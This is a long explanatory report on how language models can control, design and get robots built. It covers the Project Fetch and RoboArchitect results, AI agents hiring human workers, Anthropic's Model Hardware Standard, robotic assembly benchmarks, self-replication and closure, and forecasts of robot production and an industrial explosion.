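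Anthropic acknowledges that two teams on one day are a very small sample. If Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would still have had an even chance of finishing first. The large gap in connecting to the robot is more convincing, because the organisers could see what had held the other team up. The participants used Claude every day at work, which may have exaggerated the uplift, since half of them had to work without a familiar tool.

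Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the robot programming tasks alone and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself, though a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to go on to the next task.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone (average of 3 trials) |
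|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Five tasks, including one that only the team with Claude finished | not finished | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude on the four shared tasks. Its times varied little between trials, except when an outdated method of detecting the ball slowed it down. It handled this robot reliably in three trials, but other machines may be harder to connect to. The tasks also consisted mostly of finding the right interface and writing ordinary software, which coding agents do well. Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks required the model to control the legs.

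### Why the ball got away

Opus 4.7 failed at the last step. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The volunteers' own programs had failed in the same way the year before. But people using a hand controller could nudge the ball back. They saw it drift, judged how the drift related to their last command and changed the next one.

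A simplified calculation shows why this task needs closed-loop control. Suppose the robot pushes the ball with a narrow, smooth nose at speed v, and the centre of the ball is a small distance y to one side of the line of the push. The force acts through the ball's centre, so it drives the ball further to that side, at a speed of about v y / R, where R is the ball's radius. The error therefore feeds itself and grows exponentially:

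y(t) = y₀ e^(vt/R)

For a ball with a radius of 20 cm, an initial error of 1 cm grows to 2.7 cm after the robot has walked 20 cm, and to about 7 cm after 40 cm. A program that lines the robot up carefully and then walks it straight ahead will lose the ball within a metre. More careful aim helps only a little, since halving the initial error lets the robot walk just 14 cm further before losing the ball.

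The robot has to detect the drift and steer against it before the error gets too large. At half a metre per second, it covers 20 cm in 0.4 seconds, so a program that takes a second to process a picture will react too late. Walking at a tenth of that speed would give it ten times as long to react. Moving in short bursts and pausing to take another picture would also work. The program therefore has to match the robot's speed to the delay in its sensing and steer by the right amount, which a programmer normally finds by trying settings on the machine.

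A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software. That is plausible, but they had not shown it. The failure matters for robots in general because driving over uneven ground, inserting a plug and carrying a full cup all require a machine to correct errors while they are still small.

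### Ways for a language model to drive a robot

One method is for the model to write the controller in advance. The robot then runs ordinary code, which can react in milliseconds without waiting for the model. For the ramp robot, the code might measure the wheel speed and set the motor power by the rule

power = base power + k × (desired speed − measured speed)

The model has to choose k well, because the robot barely responds if k is too small, and its speed may swing back and forth if k is too large.

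*Code as Policies* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a language model writing programs to control a robot. These programs typically combine functions for finding objects with motion primitives, which are ready-made movements such as moving the hand to a point or closing the gripper. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a version in which a person corrects the program in plain language and gradually builds up complex skills. This method needs no recorded demonstrations, but people still have to supply the primitives. *RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the CaP-X benchmark as evidence that coding agents depend heavily on how good these handwritten movements are.

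Some movements, such as keeping a four-legged robot upright on gravel, are too complicated to write down as rules. Reinforcement learning can find the right motor currents, usually in a simulator, but it needs a reward, which is a formula that scores each attempt. *Eureka* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write that formula as code. The formula is used to train a separate, much faster controller, and the language model never controls the robot itself.

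Writing a good reward is hard. A reward for the ramp robot could add points for height gained and subtract points for energy used and for tipping over. If the model rewarded wheel speed instead, training could produce a robot that scores well by spinning its wheels at the bottom of the ramp. If the training results reveal the mistake, the model can revise the formula and train again. Any error in the simulator, such as a wrong friction value, also carries over into what the robot learns.

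A language model can instead choose each action itself, replying to a camera picture with the next movement. This needs no training and lets the model use all the information it has about the scene. The drawback is delay, because if a reply takes three seconds, the ramp robot travels 1.2 metres at its climbing speed before the next command arrives. An arm on a table can wait between movements, so the method suits slow tasks with objects that stay where they are. The method could not have kept the beach ball in line unless the robot stopped after every nudge.

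Vision-language-action models are meant to avoid both the delay and the need for handwritten movements. Developers take a model trained on pictures and text and train it further on recordings of robots until it turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These specialised models can be quick and dexterous on familiar tasks, but they often fail when the objects, the task or the robot changes. Developers then usually record new demonstrations and retrain the model, which takes a lot of work for every new machine.

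### Claude rewrites the software around a robot model

RoboArchitect, from October 2026, leaves the robot model unchanged and has a general language model, Claude Opus 5, rewrite the software around it. This software receives the camera images, depth measurements and gripper position at every step and decides what the arm does. At first it only passes on the robot model's commands. Claude then studies recordings of the runs, works out why they failed and writes a new version. The system keeps the new version only if it scores better on the practice episodes, and stops after at most five rounds.

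The new software can follow the robot model, ignore it or move the arm with its own code. It can also use tools that detect objects, outline them or suggest a grip. Claude added a routine that lifts a jammed arm clear, and another that reaches in from the side when something blocks the way from above. Claude also gave the software a memory, in which the robot recorded facts such as the depth of a successful grasp.

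Wu and colleagues tested ten combinations of a robot model and a simulated benchmark on episodes that Claude had not seen. On familiar tasks in new arrangements, the average success rate rose from 9.7 to 43.3 per cent. Claude's first version reached 21.4 per cent, so about two thirds of the gain came from later rounds. On new tasks that called for similar skills, the average rose from 12.7 to 40.2 per cent.

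The starting scores were low because most of the robot models were working outside the conditions they were trained in. In some tests, for example, the researchers had swapped the positions of familiar objects. The gains were largest where the benchmark was far from the robot model's training data. Two of the robot models had each been trained on the benchmark used to test them, and Claude's software helped one much more than the other. On RoboCasa-365, the success rate stayed at about 28 per cent on new arrangements and rose only from 73.5 to 77.5 per cent on new tasks. On RoboCerebra, it rose from 20 to 49.3 per cent on new arrangements and from 26 to 80 per cent on new tasks.

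### General models against specialised ones

Wu and colleagues tested the robot model, X-VLA, after training only on general robot data. For two of the benchmarks, they also tested a version with extra training on the benchmark itself, which allows a fairly direct comparison between code from a general model and a specially trained robot model.

| Benchmark and test | X-VLA alone | X-VLA with Claude's software | X-VLA with extra training |
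|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench, new arrangements | 7.3 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| VLABench, new tasks | 1.2 | 72.5 | 32.1 |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new arrangements | 0.0 | 87.5 | 70.8 |
| SimplerEnv WidowX, new tasks | 0.0 | 66.7 | 87.5 |

(The WidowX figures are success rates in per cent. VLABench also gives points for partial progress.)

Claude's software won three of the four comparisons. On WidowX, a small robot arm, even its first version scored 77.1 per cent on the new arrangements. X-VLA alone had scored zero there, so Claude's code and the extra tools probably accounted for most of the score. Wu and colleagues report that when a robot model contributed nothing useful, the revised software stopped using it and moved the arm based on its own view of the scene.

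The software relied on object detectors and a grasp generator that other researchers had trained, and on existing code that turns a point in a picture into a position in space. X-VLA with extra training had none of these aids, so the results don't compare Claude alone with a robot model. They support the narrower but still useful conclusion that, for an unfamiliar arm and a simple task, rewriting the surrounding code can work at least as well as collecting new demonstrations.

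General models seem to do best when another system handles the fine movements. A 2026 study by Berman and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that leading coding models are more capable when they can call on trained robot models than when they control the motion directly. GPT-6 Astra's high score on the simulated kitchen tasks in RLE-Bench shows how quickly general models are improving, but controlling contact directly remains the harder problem. A program can aim a gripper at a mug from a picture, but tightening the grip just enough to stop the mug slipping depends on force and touch signals, which Brooks says engineers still cannot record well.

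Simulation also leaves out much of the work of learning from failure. Claude needed recordings of many failed attempts, and a simulator automatically puts the objects back after each one. With a real arm, a person usually has to put them back, unless the robot can reset the scene itself, as in ENPIRE.

No recordings exist of a robot that a language model has just designed, and a robot model trained on other machines may be useless on it. The most likely way to control it is for the language model to write the controller, or to write a reward function and train a controller in a simulator. The WidowX result is encouraging for that approach, but the WidowX is a well-documented arm that already had low-level code for moving its hand to a given position. For a new body, a person or a model would first have to write that code and test it on the physical robot.

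## Who or what would build the robot

Testing new control code requires a physical robot. A language model has no hands to build one, but it can direct people, send files to factories that make parts to order, or control robots that assemble the parts. A real project would probably combine these methods.

### People as the hands

A person can wire a motor from written instructions without knowing whether a human or a model wrote them. The person also supplies the tacit skill that a model lacks. Having no hands therefore limits a model less if it can find people, tell them what to do and arrange for someone to pay them.

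AI agents have already hired people for ordinary building work. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent called Luna. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna found painters, instructed them by phone and hired a contractor for the furniture. It used human workers because, as Andon Labs put it, "General-purpose robotics isn't quite there yet". Fortune (2026) reports that, for a café the company runs in a similar way, an agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made job offers.

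Building a robot is harder to delegate than painting a wall because a painter knows what the finished wall should look like, while someone assembling an unfamiliar machine may not notice that a part is in backwards. The instructions therefore have to include checks, such as how much current a motor should draw when its wheel turns freely. Diode's engineers built working devices from Claude's directions, but they are electronics professionals and may have caught mistakes that a novice would miss.

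An agent can also buy the wrong things for a place it can't see. In Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, which also mentions 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. For a robot, an agent might similarly order connectors that need a crimping tool the builder doesn't own. The café staff knew enough about cooking eggs to catch the mistake, but a hired assembler may not recognise a motor with too little torque.

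Some websites now let software hire people directly. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post and pay for tasks, and within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks on public display on 20 February. About a third came through software connections instead of the web page, though people may have been behind some of those. Willing workers were plentiful, with a median of 29 applications per task and a median price of $25 per worker.

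There is much less evidence of finished work. The site listed 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of them had no record of any worker filling a place. Workers could do about 92 per cent of all the listed tasks remotely, and only about 25 needed someone in a particular location. People will evidently apply to work for an agent, but these figures are little evidence that an agent could get a machine built this way.

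Labour costs would rarely stop a small project. Even at RoboBuilder's hardest level, a median-sized working robot would take an estimated four and a half hours of labour, which would cost $135 at an assumed $30 an hour.

The agents at Andon Labs depended on people for legal and financial backing as well as labour. The company signed the lease, and Fortune reports that it legally employs the two full-time shop workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay. An agent without such a backer would need money, a delivery address and someone to sign for parcels.

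### Parts made to order

Contract manufacturers already sell much of the fabrication by the piece. They cut sheet metal, machine aluminium, print plastic and assemble circuit boards from files that customers send. An agent with a way to pay can order from them much as a person would. The manufacturers' checks also catch some mistakes, as they did with OpenAI's device for talking to Codex.

A robot's parts usually arrive unassembled. Many contract manufacturers will also assemble a product, but they first have to prepare instructions, fixtures and tests. That cost is easier to bear when it is spread over a thousand machines, so a single robot is normally cheaper to assemble by hand.

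A 3D printer in the same room shortens the wait, but somebody has to load the plastic, remove the finished part and clear away failed prints. Workshops where machines do most of the cutting and shaping still need people for small jobs like these. A robot arm and a camera could do some of these jobs if one program could run all the equipment. According to Anthropic, connecting the hardware in a laboratory or factory typically takes weeks or months, because most devices don't communicate with each other and specialists have to write a separate link for each.

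### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a shared specification that lets AI agents find and operate physical devices. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that the company released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026. MHS works with models from any developer, but only a small group of organisations has access so far.

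Each device gets a driver, a program that translates between a computer and the hardware. An MHS driver offers simple commands, such as "read" to get the current temperature and "write" to set a new one. It also presents the device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can discover the device without a specially written translator.

An agent can't learn from commands alone how heavy an arm is or how fast it can safely move. The person setting up the device writes these facts in plain language in labelled fields called tags, or answers questions from an agent that fills in the tags. The driver uses the tags to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

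NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* gives the example of a manufacturer that restricts the speed and angles at which a heavy arm may move. A speed limit is effective because the energy of a moving arm depends on the square of its speed:

E = ½ m v²

A 20 kg moving part carries 10 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second but only about 0.6 joules at 0.25 metres per second. An enforced limit would protect people nearby even if the agent misjudged the arm's weight. It would protect them less if the person who wrote the tag made the same mistake, or if someone later fitted a heavier tool without updating the file. Limits on individual devices also can't prevent collisions between two arms that each obey their own limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation starts to cover AI-based safety functions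 on 20 January 2027.

An agent can control the devices through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to other software), typed commands or code files. Code works best for fast or long jobs. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it understood how its adjustments moved the beam. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

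The early results come from Anthropic and its partners. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company, an agent developed a controller that recovers a laser's required frequency without human help 99.3 per cent of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times as fast as before, using equipment connected to three computers with incompatible interfaces. Most of the projects concern laboratory instruments, and none involves building a machine.

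The standard also works only with equipment that has a programming interface, which a bench vice lacks. A model with access to a device may still misunderstand what is happening in it. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook errors for software bugs until researchers guided it to see that foam in the protein samples was causing them. Universal Robots plans to support the standard and Doosan Robotics is testing it on its robot arms, so agents may soon use it to control machines that can assemble things.

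### Furniture on request

A robot can assemble a whole object from a spoken request if someone has made suitable parts beforehand. *Speech to Reality* (Kyaw, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at MIT. Speech software turns the request into text, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the object requested, and a text-to-3D model generates a shape. Another program divides the space around the shape into 10 cm cubes and assigns a ready-made block to every cube that the shape touches. The blocks hold together with magnets, so the robot arm doesn't need to turn screws. The system built stools, shelves, tables and a dog, each within five minutes.

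The generated shapes often needed changes before the arm could build them. The workspace had room for 180 blocks (6 × 5 × 6), but the team owned only 40, so the program shrank any object that needed more. It also removed blocks that stuck out too far without support, shortened tall free-standing columns, and ordered the steps so that each block connected to the ground or to an earlier block. In a trial with a stool, a shelf, a table and a letter T, all four designs failed at least one check before correction. The team also had to limit the arm's speed because vibration and impact could knock blocks loose.

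A follow-up by Kyaw, Gupta and colleagues, *Text to Robotic Assembly of Multi Component Objects using 3D Generative AI* (2025), added flat panels as a second type of part. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected where the panels belonged, such as on the seat and back of a chair. Across five objects, 32 people found its choices acceptable 90.6 per cent of the time. That figure measures the design, not how often the robot assembled it successfully. *Making Physical Objects with Generative AI and Robotic Assembly* (2025) suggests that even a home-built arm made from 3D-printed parts could do the assembly, so the equipment need not be expensive.

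Blox-Net, from the University of California, Berkeley, provides better evidence of reliability. Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a word such as "giraffe" and a set of blocks. The model designed an arrangement, and a simulator helped adjust it so that small placement errors would not topple it. Another model recognised the intended object in 63.5 per cent of the designs. A robot arm with a suction gripper then built some of the designs ten times each with almost no failures, although people helped reset the blocks between runs.

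These systems succeed partly because their parts are designed to avoid the hard steps in assembly. Magnets pull blocks into line, and loose blocks only have to rest on each other. A designer could do the same for robots by using self-contained modules, like those in the Northwestern University robots that crossed gravel and mud. Someone would still have to make the modules, with their motors, batteries and circuit boards.

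### From stacking bricks to assembling a motor

Tests with interlocking toy bricks show how quickly success rates drop as assembly gets harder. *WORKBENCHMARK* (2026) sets 400 tasks with LEGO Duplo bricks. Ma, Swoboda and colleagues built a system that works out which brick could come off the finished model, then which could come off what remains, until none are left. It reverses that order to get the assembly plan, and separate programs then locate the bricks and move the arm. They compared this system with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, both with and without extra training on these tasks.

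| System (success rate, per cent) | Two bricks stacked | Three to five bricks stacked | Varied shapes | Shapes with overhangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward planner, simulated | 94 | 87 | 67 | 62 |
| π0.5 with extra training, simulated | 82 | 63 | 23 | 2 |
| π0.5 without extra training, simulated | 70 | 59 | 19 | 5 |
| Backward planner, real arm | 90 | 90 | 70 | not reported |

Without extra training, π0.5 did not clearly do better when given the better plans, because it could not place bricks accurately enough to follow them. This supports the sceptics' view that knowing the right order is the easier part. But the backward planner did much better when conventional software controlled the movement, and coding agents are getting better at writing such software.

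Assembling an industrial product also involves screws, plugs, gears and soft hoses. *LABIT* (Schempp, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the electric drives in e-bikes. The parts cost about €90 and include a rotor, a stator (the fixed part of a motor), a simple gearbox and control electronics. Assembly takes 59 steps. The team ran the assembly five times on a real robot arm that senses force, using a program hand-written by engineers.

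| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grasping a part (average) | 100% |
| Inserting a part (average) | 82.3% |
| Driving a screw (average) | 80% |
| Inserting the outside plug | 40% |
| Turning over and attaching the middle housing | 20% |
| Turning over and aligning the housing module | 0% |

The housings slipped in the gripper as the arm turned them, and the program could not detect the slip because it did not use the camera. Other parts jammed because they were slightly misaligned. After each failure, a person corrected the assembly before the robot attempted the next step. Without that help, none of the five runs would have produced a finished drive.

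Long assemblies need very reliable steps. For all 59 to succeed in 90 per cent of runs, assuming that failures are independent, each step would have to succeed with probability

p = 0.90^(1/59) ≈ 0.998

Even the perfect grasping record doesn't establish this. The robot made 125 grasps without a failure, 25 in each run, but by the 3/n rule its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.4 per cent. At that rate, all 25 grasps would succeed in only about 54 per cent of runs (0.976²⁵).

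Schempp and colleagues deliberately chose a simple method and describe its results as closer to a lower bound. A robot that watched the housing, noticed it slipping and tried again should do considerably better. But a feeder made grasping easy by presenting the parts in known positions. The benchmark also has versions in which parts lie loose on a plate or jumbled in a box, but the team has not yet reported results for those.

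### Factories where robots build robots

Companies that make industrial robots have used them in their own factories for decades. In 2003, the magazine Business 2.0 reported that robots at Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, were building about 50 robots per 24-hour shift and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. In 2018, ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company, announced plans for a less automated robot factory in Shanghai, with its two-armed YuMi robots assembling small parts alongside people.

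Automation suits jobs that repeat exactly, such as machining castings, carrying parts between stations and driving the same screws on every unit. People more often handle flexible cables, unusual faults and maintenance. Even a factory that runs unsupervised for a month depends on people to stock it beforehand and repair it afterwards.

These factories are weak evidence that robots could build a new design straight from its files. Engineers prepare fixtures, feeders and programs for a product that will hardly change, then spread the cost over thousands of units. A robot that a language model has just designed would have no such production line. If agents could write the programs and design the fixtures, small batches would become cheaper, but someone would still have to install and adjust the equipment.

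### Closure and the parts nobody makes on site

Even a factory with no workers needs chips, magnets and steel from other factories. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. A system with full closure could build a complete copy of itself from only raw materials and energy.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction. His machine had a constructor A that builds whatever a description specifies, a copier B that duplicates descriptions, and a controller C that operates both. It also carried a description of all three, D(A + B + C). The controller first has the constructor build a new A + B + C from the description. It then has the copier duplicate the description and attaches the duplicate to the new machine:

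(A + B + C) + D(A + B + C) → two machines, each (A + B + C) + D(A + B + C)

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

In one version of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, it would do all of the assembly but make none of its basic parts, drawing instead on a store of rigid bars, muscles, switches and other ready-made elements. He acknowledged in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966 after his death, that taking these elements for granted left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

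RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, had nearly the opposite limitation. Early versions could print roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but a person had to assemble them and buy the motors, electronics, heating element and metal rods. RepRap's developers call the bought parts "vitamins" because the machine needs them but can't make them.

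Closure by weight can make a system look more independent than it is. Suppose a workshop makes robot arms that weigh 20 kg each, with this assumed breakdown:

| Part of the arm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Frame, covers and gears | 17.0 kg |
| Motor housings and windings | 2.0 kg |
| Bearings | 0.6 kg |
| Magnets | 0.3 kg |
| Chips and circuit boards | 0.1 kg |

A workshop that makes only the frame, covers and gears has a closure by weight of 17/20, or 85 per cent. If it also makes the motor housings and windings, closure rises to 95 per cent. Each kilogram of bought parts is enough for 1/(1 − C) kilograms of finished machines, where C is closure, so this change raises output per kilogram of bought parts from about 6.7 kg to 20 kg.

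But the workshop can't build a single complete arm without the last kilogram. The number of arms it can build from its stock of bought parts is

N = min(sᵢ / nᵢ)

where sᵢ is the stock of part i and nᵢ is the number each arm needs. With bearings and magnets for a thousand arms but chips for only fifty, it can build fifty. Making the frames more cheaply or from better metal doesn't change that number.

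The missing parts are hard to make for different reasons. Chips need extremely pure materials and factories that print patterns far smaller than a bacterium. Good ball bearings need hardened steel balls that are round to within a fraction of a micrometre. The strongest magnets contain rare-earth metals, which producers must separate from ore, turn into fine powder, press, heat and magnetise. China makes about nine tenths of these magnets. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on them had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

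A designer can avoid some of these parts. Plain sleeves can replace ball bearings, and some motors work without permanent magnets, though these substitutes usually add friction or weight or reduce efficiency. A system's closure therefore depends partly on how well its products are designed, and a language model could help find such substitutes. Chips are the hardest parts to replace, but they are small enough to store. If a simple robot needs 5 grams of chips, 10 kg would be enough for 2,000 robots.

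## What this means for forecasts of embodied AI

A store of chips for 2,000 robots is useful only if machines or people can do the rest of the work. Forecasters disagree widely about when machines will be able to do it. Some of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI leave out embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine.

### A model car as a test of general intelligence

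Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has two long-running questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of what people can do. The harder question is when somebody will announce the first "general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the criteria. A single system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, average at least 90 per cent on a large set of expert questions, and pass a programming test. Given suitable robotic equipment, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. The easier question has no physical test.

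In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the harder one. Only part of this gap of just over three years can be attributed to robotics lagging behind other abilities, because the remaining tests differ too. The weaker question has an easier conversation test, and it replaces the expert questions and programming with school mathematics, ambiguous sentences and an old video game.

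The harder question also resolves only once a system has passed every test. Suppose forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance that a system would pass all three non-physical tests by November 2030. If the chances were independent, they would have to give the model car test a 62.5 per cent chance by then for the chance of passing all four to be 50 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Those forecasters would expect a system to pass the model car test before November 2030.

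Some of the forecasts also look stale. A quarter of the probability in the combined forecast for the weaker question fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Either people had not updated their predictions or they thought an existing system already qualified. In October 2025, the Metaculus medians were October 2027 and June 2033, and the gap between the medians shrank by about two and a half years over the next twelve months. Growing confidence in robotics may explain part of that, but the gap would have changed similarly if people had changed their minds about any other test.

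The car is also an odd measure of physical ability, because the system receives the parts and instructions, doesn't have to design anything, and needs only one successful demonstration. Suppose assembling the car takes 200 steps and a robot completes each one 99 per cent of the time. The robot would complete the whole car in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.99²⁰⁰), but a team that tried ten times would have roughly a 76 per cent chance of at least one success. A robot too unreliable for factory use could therefore settle the question.

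*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition is too strict for anyone interested in remote work or scientific research, because robotics lags behind, and too loose because it includes no long projects or new scientific ideas.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, said 2047.

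Forecasters using the definition without robots gave a date about twenty years later than those using the definition with them. Being better than nine out of ten professionals in every office job is a much higher bar than passing four tests, and the two groups of forecasters also differ. These dates are of very little help in predicting when robots will do physical work.

### From capable software to robot factories

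People who expect rapid progress base their forecasts on how general models have improved. For instance, Opus 4.7, which worked quickly with the robot dog in Project Fetch, is a general coding model. If robotics skill is largely a by-product of better coding and vision, it could improve as quickly as they do.

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate machinery. He reasons that it would have to master mechanical engineering and animation, which need spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. He denies that hardware is the obstacle, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with prostheses that end in two rigid fingers.

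This is a good answer to Brooks's point about crude robot hands but a weaker one to his point about touch. The people who operated those machines and hooks already had years of experience with objects, and a wearer can feel how hard the hook's cable is pulling. Binder also accepts that current systems are not close to AGI, so his argument is about what would follow from AGI, not when it will arrive.

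The financial incentive would be strong. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot has to do 1,000 hours of human work to repay its price, which takes six weeks if it runs day and night at human speed. If it worked at a quarter of that speed and stood idle half the time, it would take about 48 weeks, not counting power, repairs and computing. A slow robot could therefore be a good investment, but one that needs a person to watch it would save almost nothing.

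Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how growth could then feed on itself. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect three stages:

- AI directs human workers, before capable robots exist in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
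- Robots replace the human labour, and robot factories build more robot factories. With present physical technology, they think, the stock of machines could double about once a year.
- Very small machines build things almost atom by atom and copy themselves in days or weeks. This estimate rests partly on how fast living organisms reproduce.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers the same sequence and discusses doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources would set.

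The argument assumes that AI has already automated mental work. It also relies on Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost tends to fall by a steady percentage each time the total number made doubles. If that pattern held for robots, each doubling would take less time than the last.

Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* thought its estimates were too low. David Manheim objected that it treats differences between workers as normally distributed. If the best workers are many times better than the average, AI that brought everyone up to their level would add more than estimated. Another reader asked why evolution's fastest doubling times should limit what engineers can achieve.

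Tacit knowledge raises a doubt in the other direction. The first stage requires instructions alone to make an average worker perform like an excellent one, but the laboratories Collins studied could not build a laser from written descriptions. An AI that watches through a camera and answers questions may work better than a written description. Diode's engineers did well with Claude's directions, but they were experts, so their success is little evidence that ordinary workers would see a tenfold gain.

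### Doubling an economy every year

Binder reaches a similar doubling time by another method, finding that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. The analysis treats robots and computer chips as products that replace workers, then uses von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which the industries can expand together without any of them running short.

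This treatment largely avoids the problem of closure, since the system that copies itself is the whole economy, including its chip factories and bearing makers. It also explains why growth would be much faster than it is today. People now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it. An automated economy could manufacture its workers and reinvest nearly everything. Binder calculates that if it reinvested only half of its output, output would double every 20 months.

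He assumes American production methods from 2017, no new technology, and machines that can already do all the physical work. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change his figure. With construction delays, the doubling time would still be well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels would bring it closer to two years.

Starting from today's economy would take longer. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He argues that if one task in twenty still needed people, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it until output had grown twentyfold. That holds only if they can learn the task. If it required a scarce skill, such as repairing machine tools, a shortage would begin much sooner.

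### How many robots factories could make

These calculations describe what happens after robots can do most physical work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly ordinary companies with human workers could make robots. They imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027, after robots become useful for a wide range of jobs.

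| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Plausible with rapid expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

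The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth. Continuing it to 2031 would give about 75 million robots a year. But companies started from only a few hundred units, and Denain and Rivière say that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers use them for inspection and security.

New factories cause the first delay. A robot factory would take at least six to nine months to build and equip in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant could take six to ten months. Gearboxes cause the next. A precision reducer lets a small, fast motor turn a heavy limb slowly, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and the humanoid in the estimate uses six. If every one went into humanoids, manufacturers could build

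3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000

a year, about thirty times the 2025 figure. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not limit production at anything like that level.

Better design could ease the shortage of precision reducers. If a language model found a way to build a useful arm with half as many reducers, the existing supply would be enough for twice as many arms. That would help a manufacturer more than getting the same design sooner.

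Forecasts that don't assume a sudden surge are lower. Bank of America expects yearly humanoid shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). It also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030. If shipments grow at a steady rate, they would total about 2.4 million over the five years. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus expected about 3.5 million sales for housework alone before 2031. The two forecasts can't both be right unless the bank is counting different machines.

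### Missed dates and missing data

People have long predicted capable robots, usually too early. In 1965, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016, Ford promised to have a self-driving car with no steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of these predictions came true on time.

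Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every January. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) covers self-driving cars and humanoids, and includes a section on developments he failed to foresee. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he says that many technologies went in directions nobody expected. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* contains further predictions, which run to 1 January 2036. Because his predictions can be checked on stated dates, his scepticism deserves more attention than that of someone who says only that robotics is hard.

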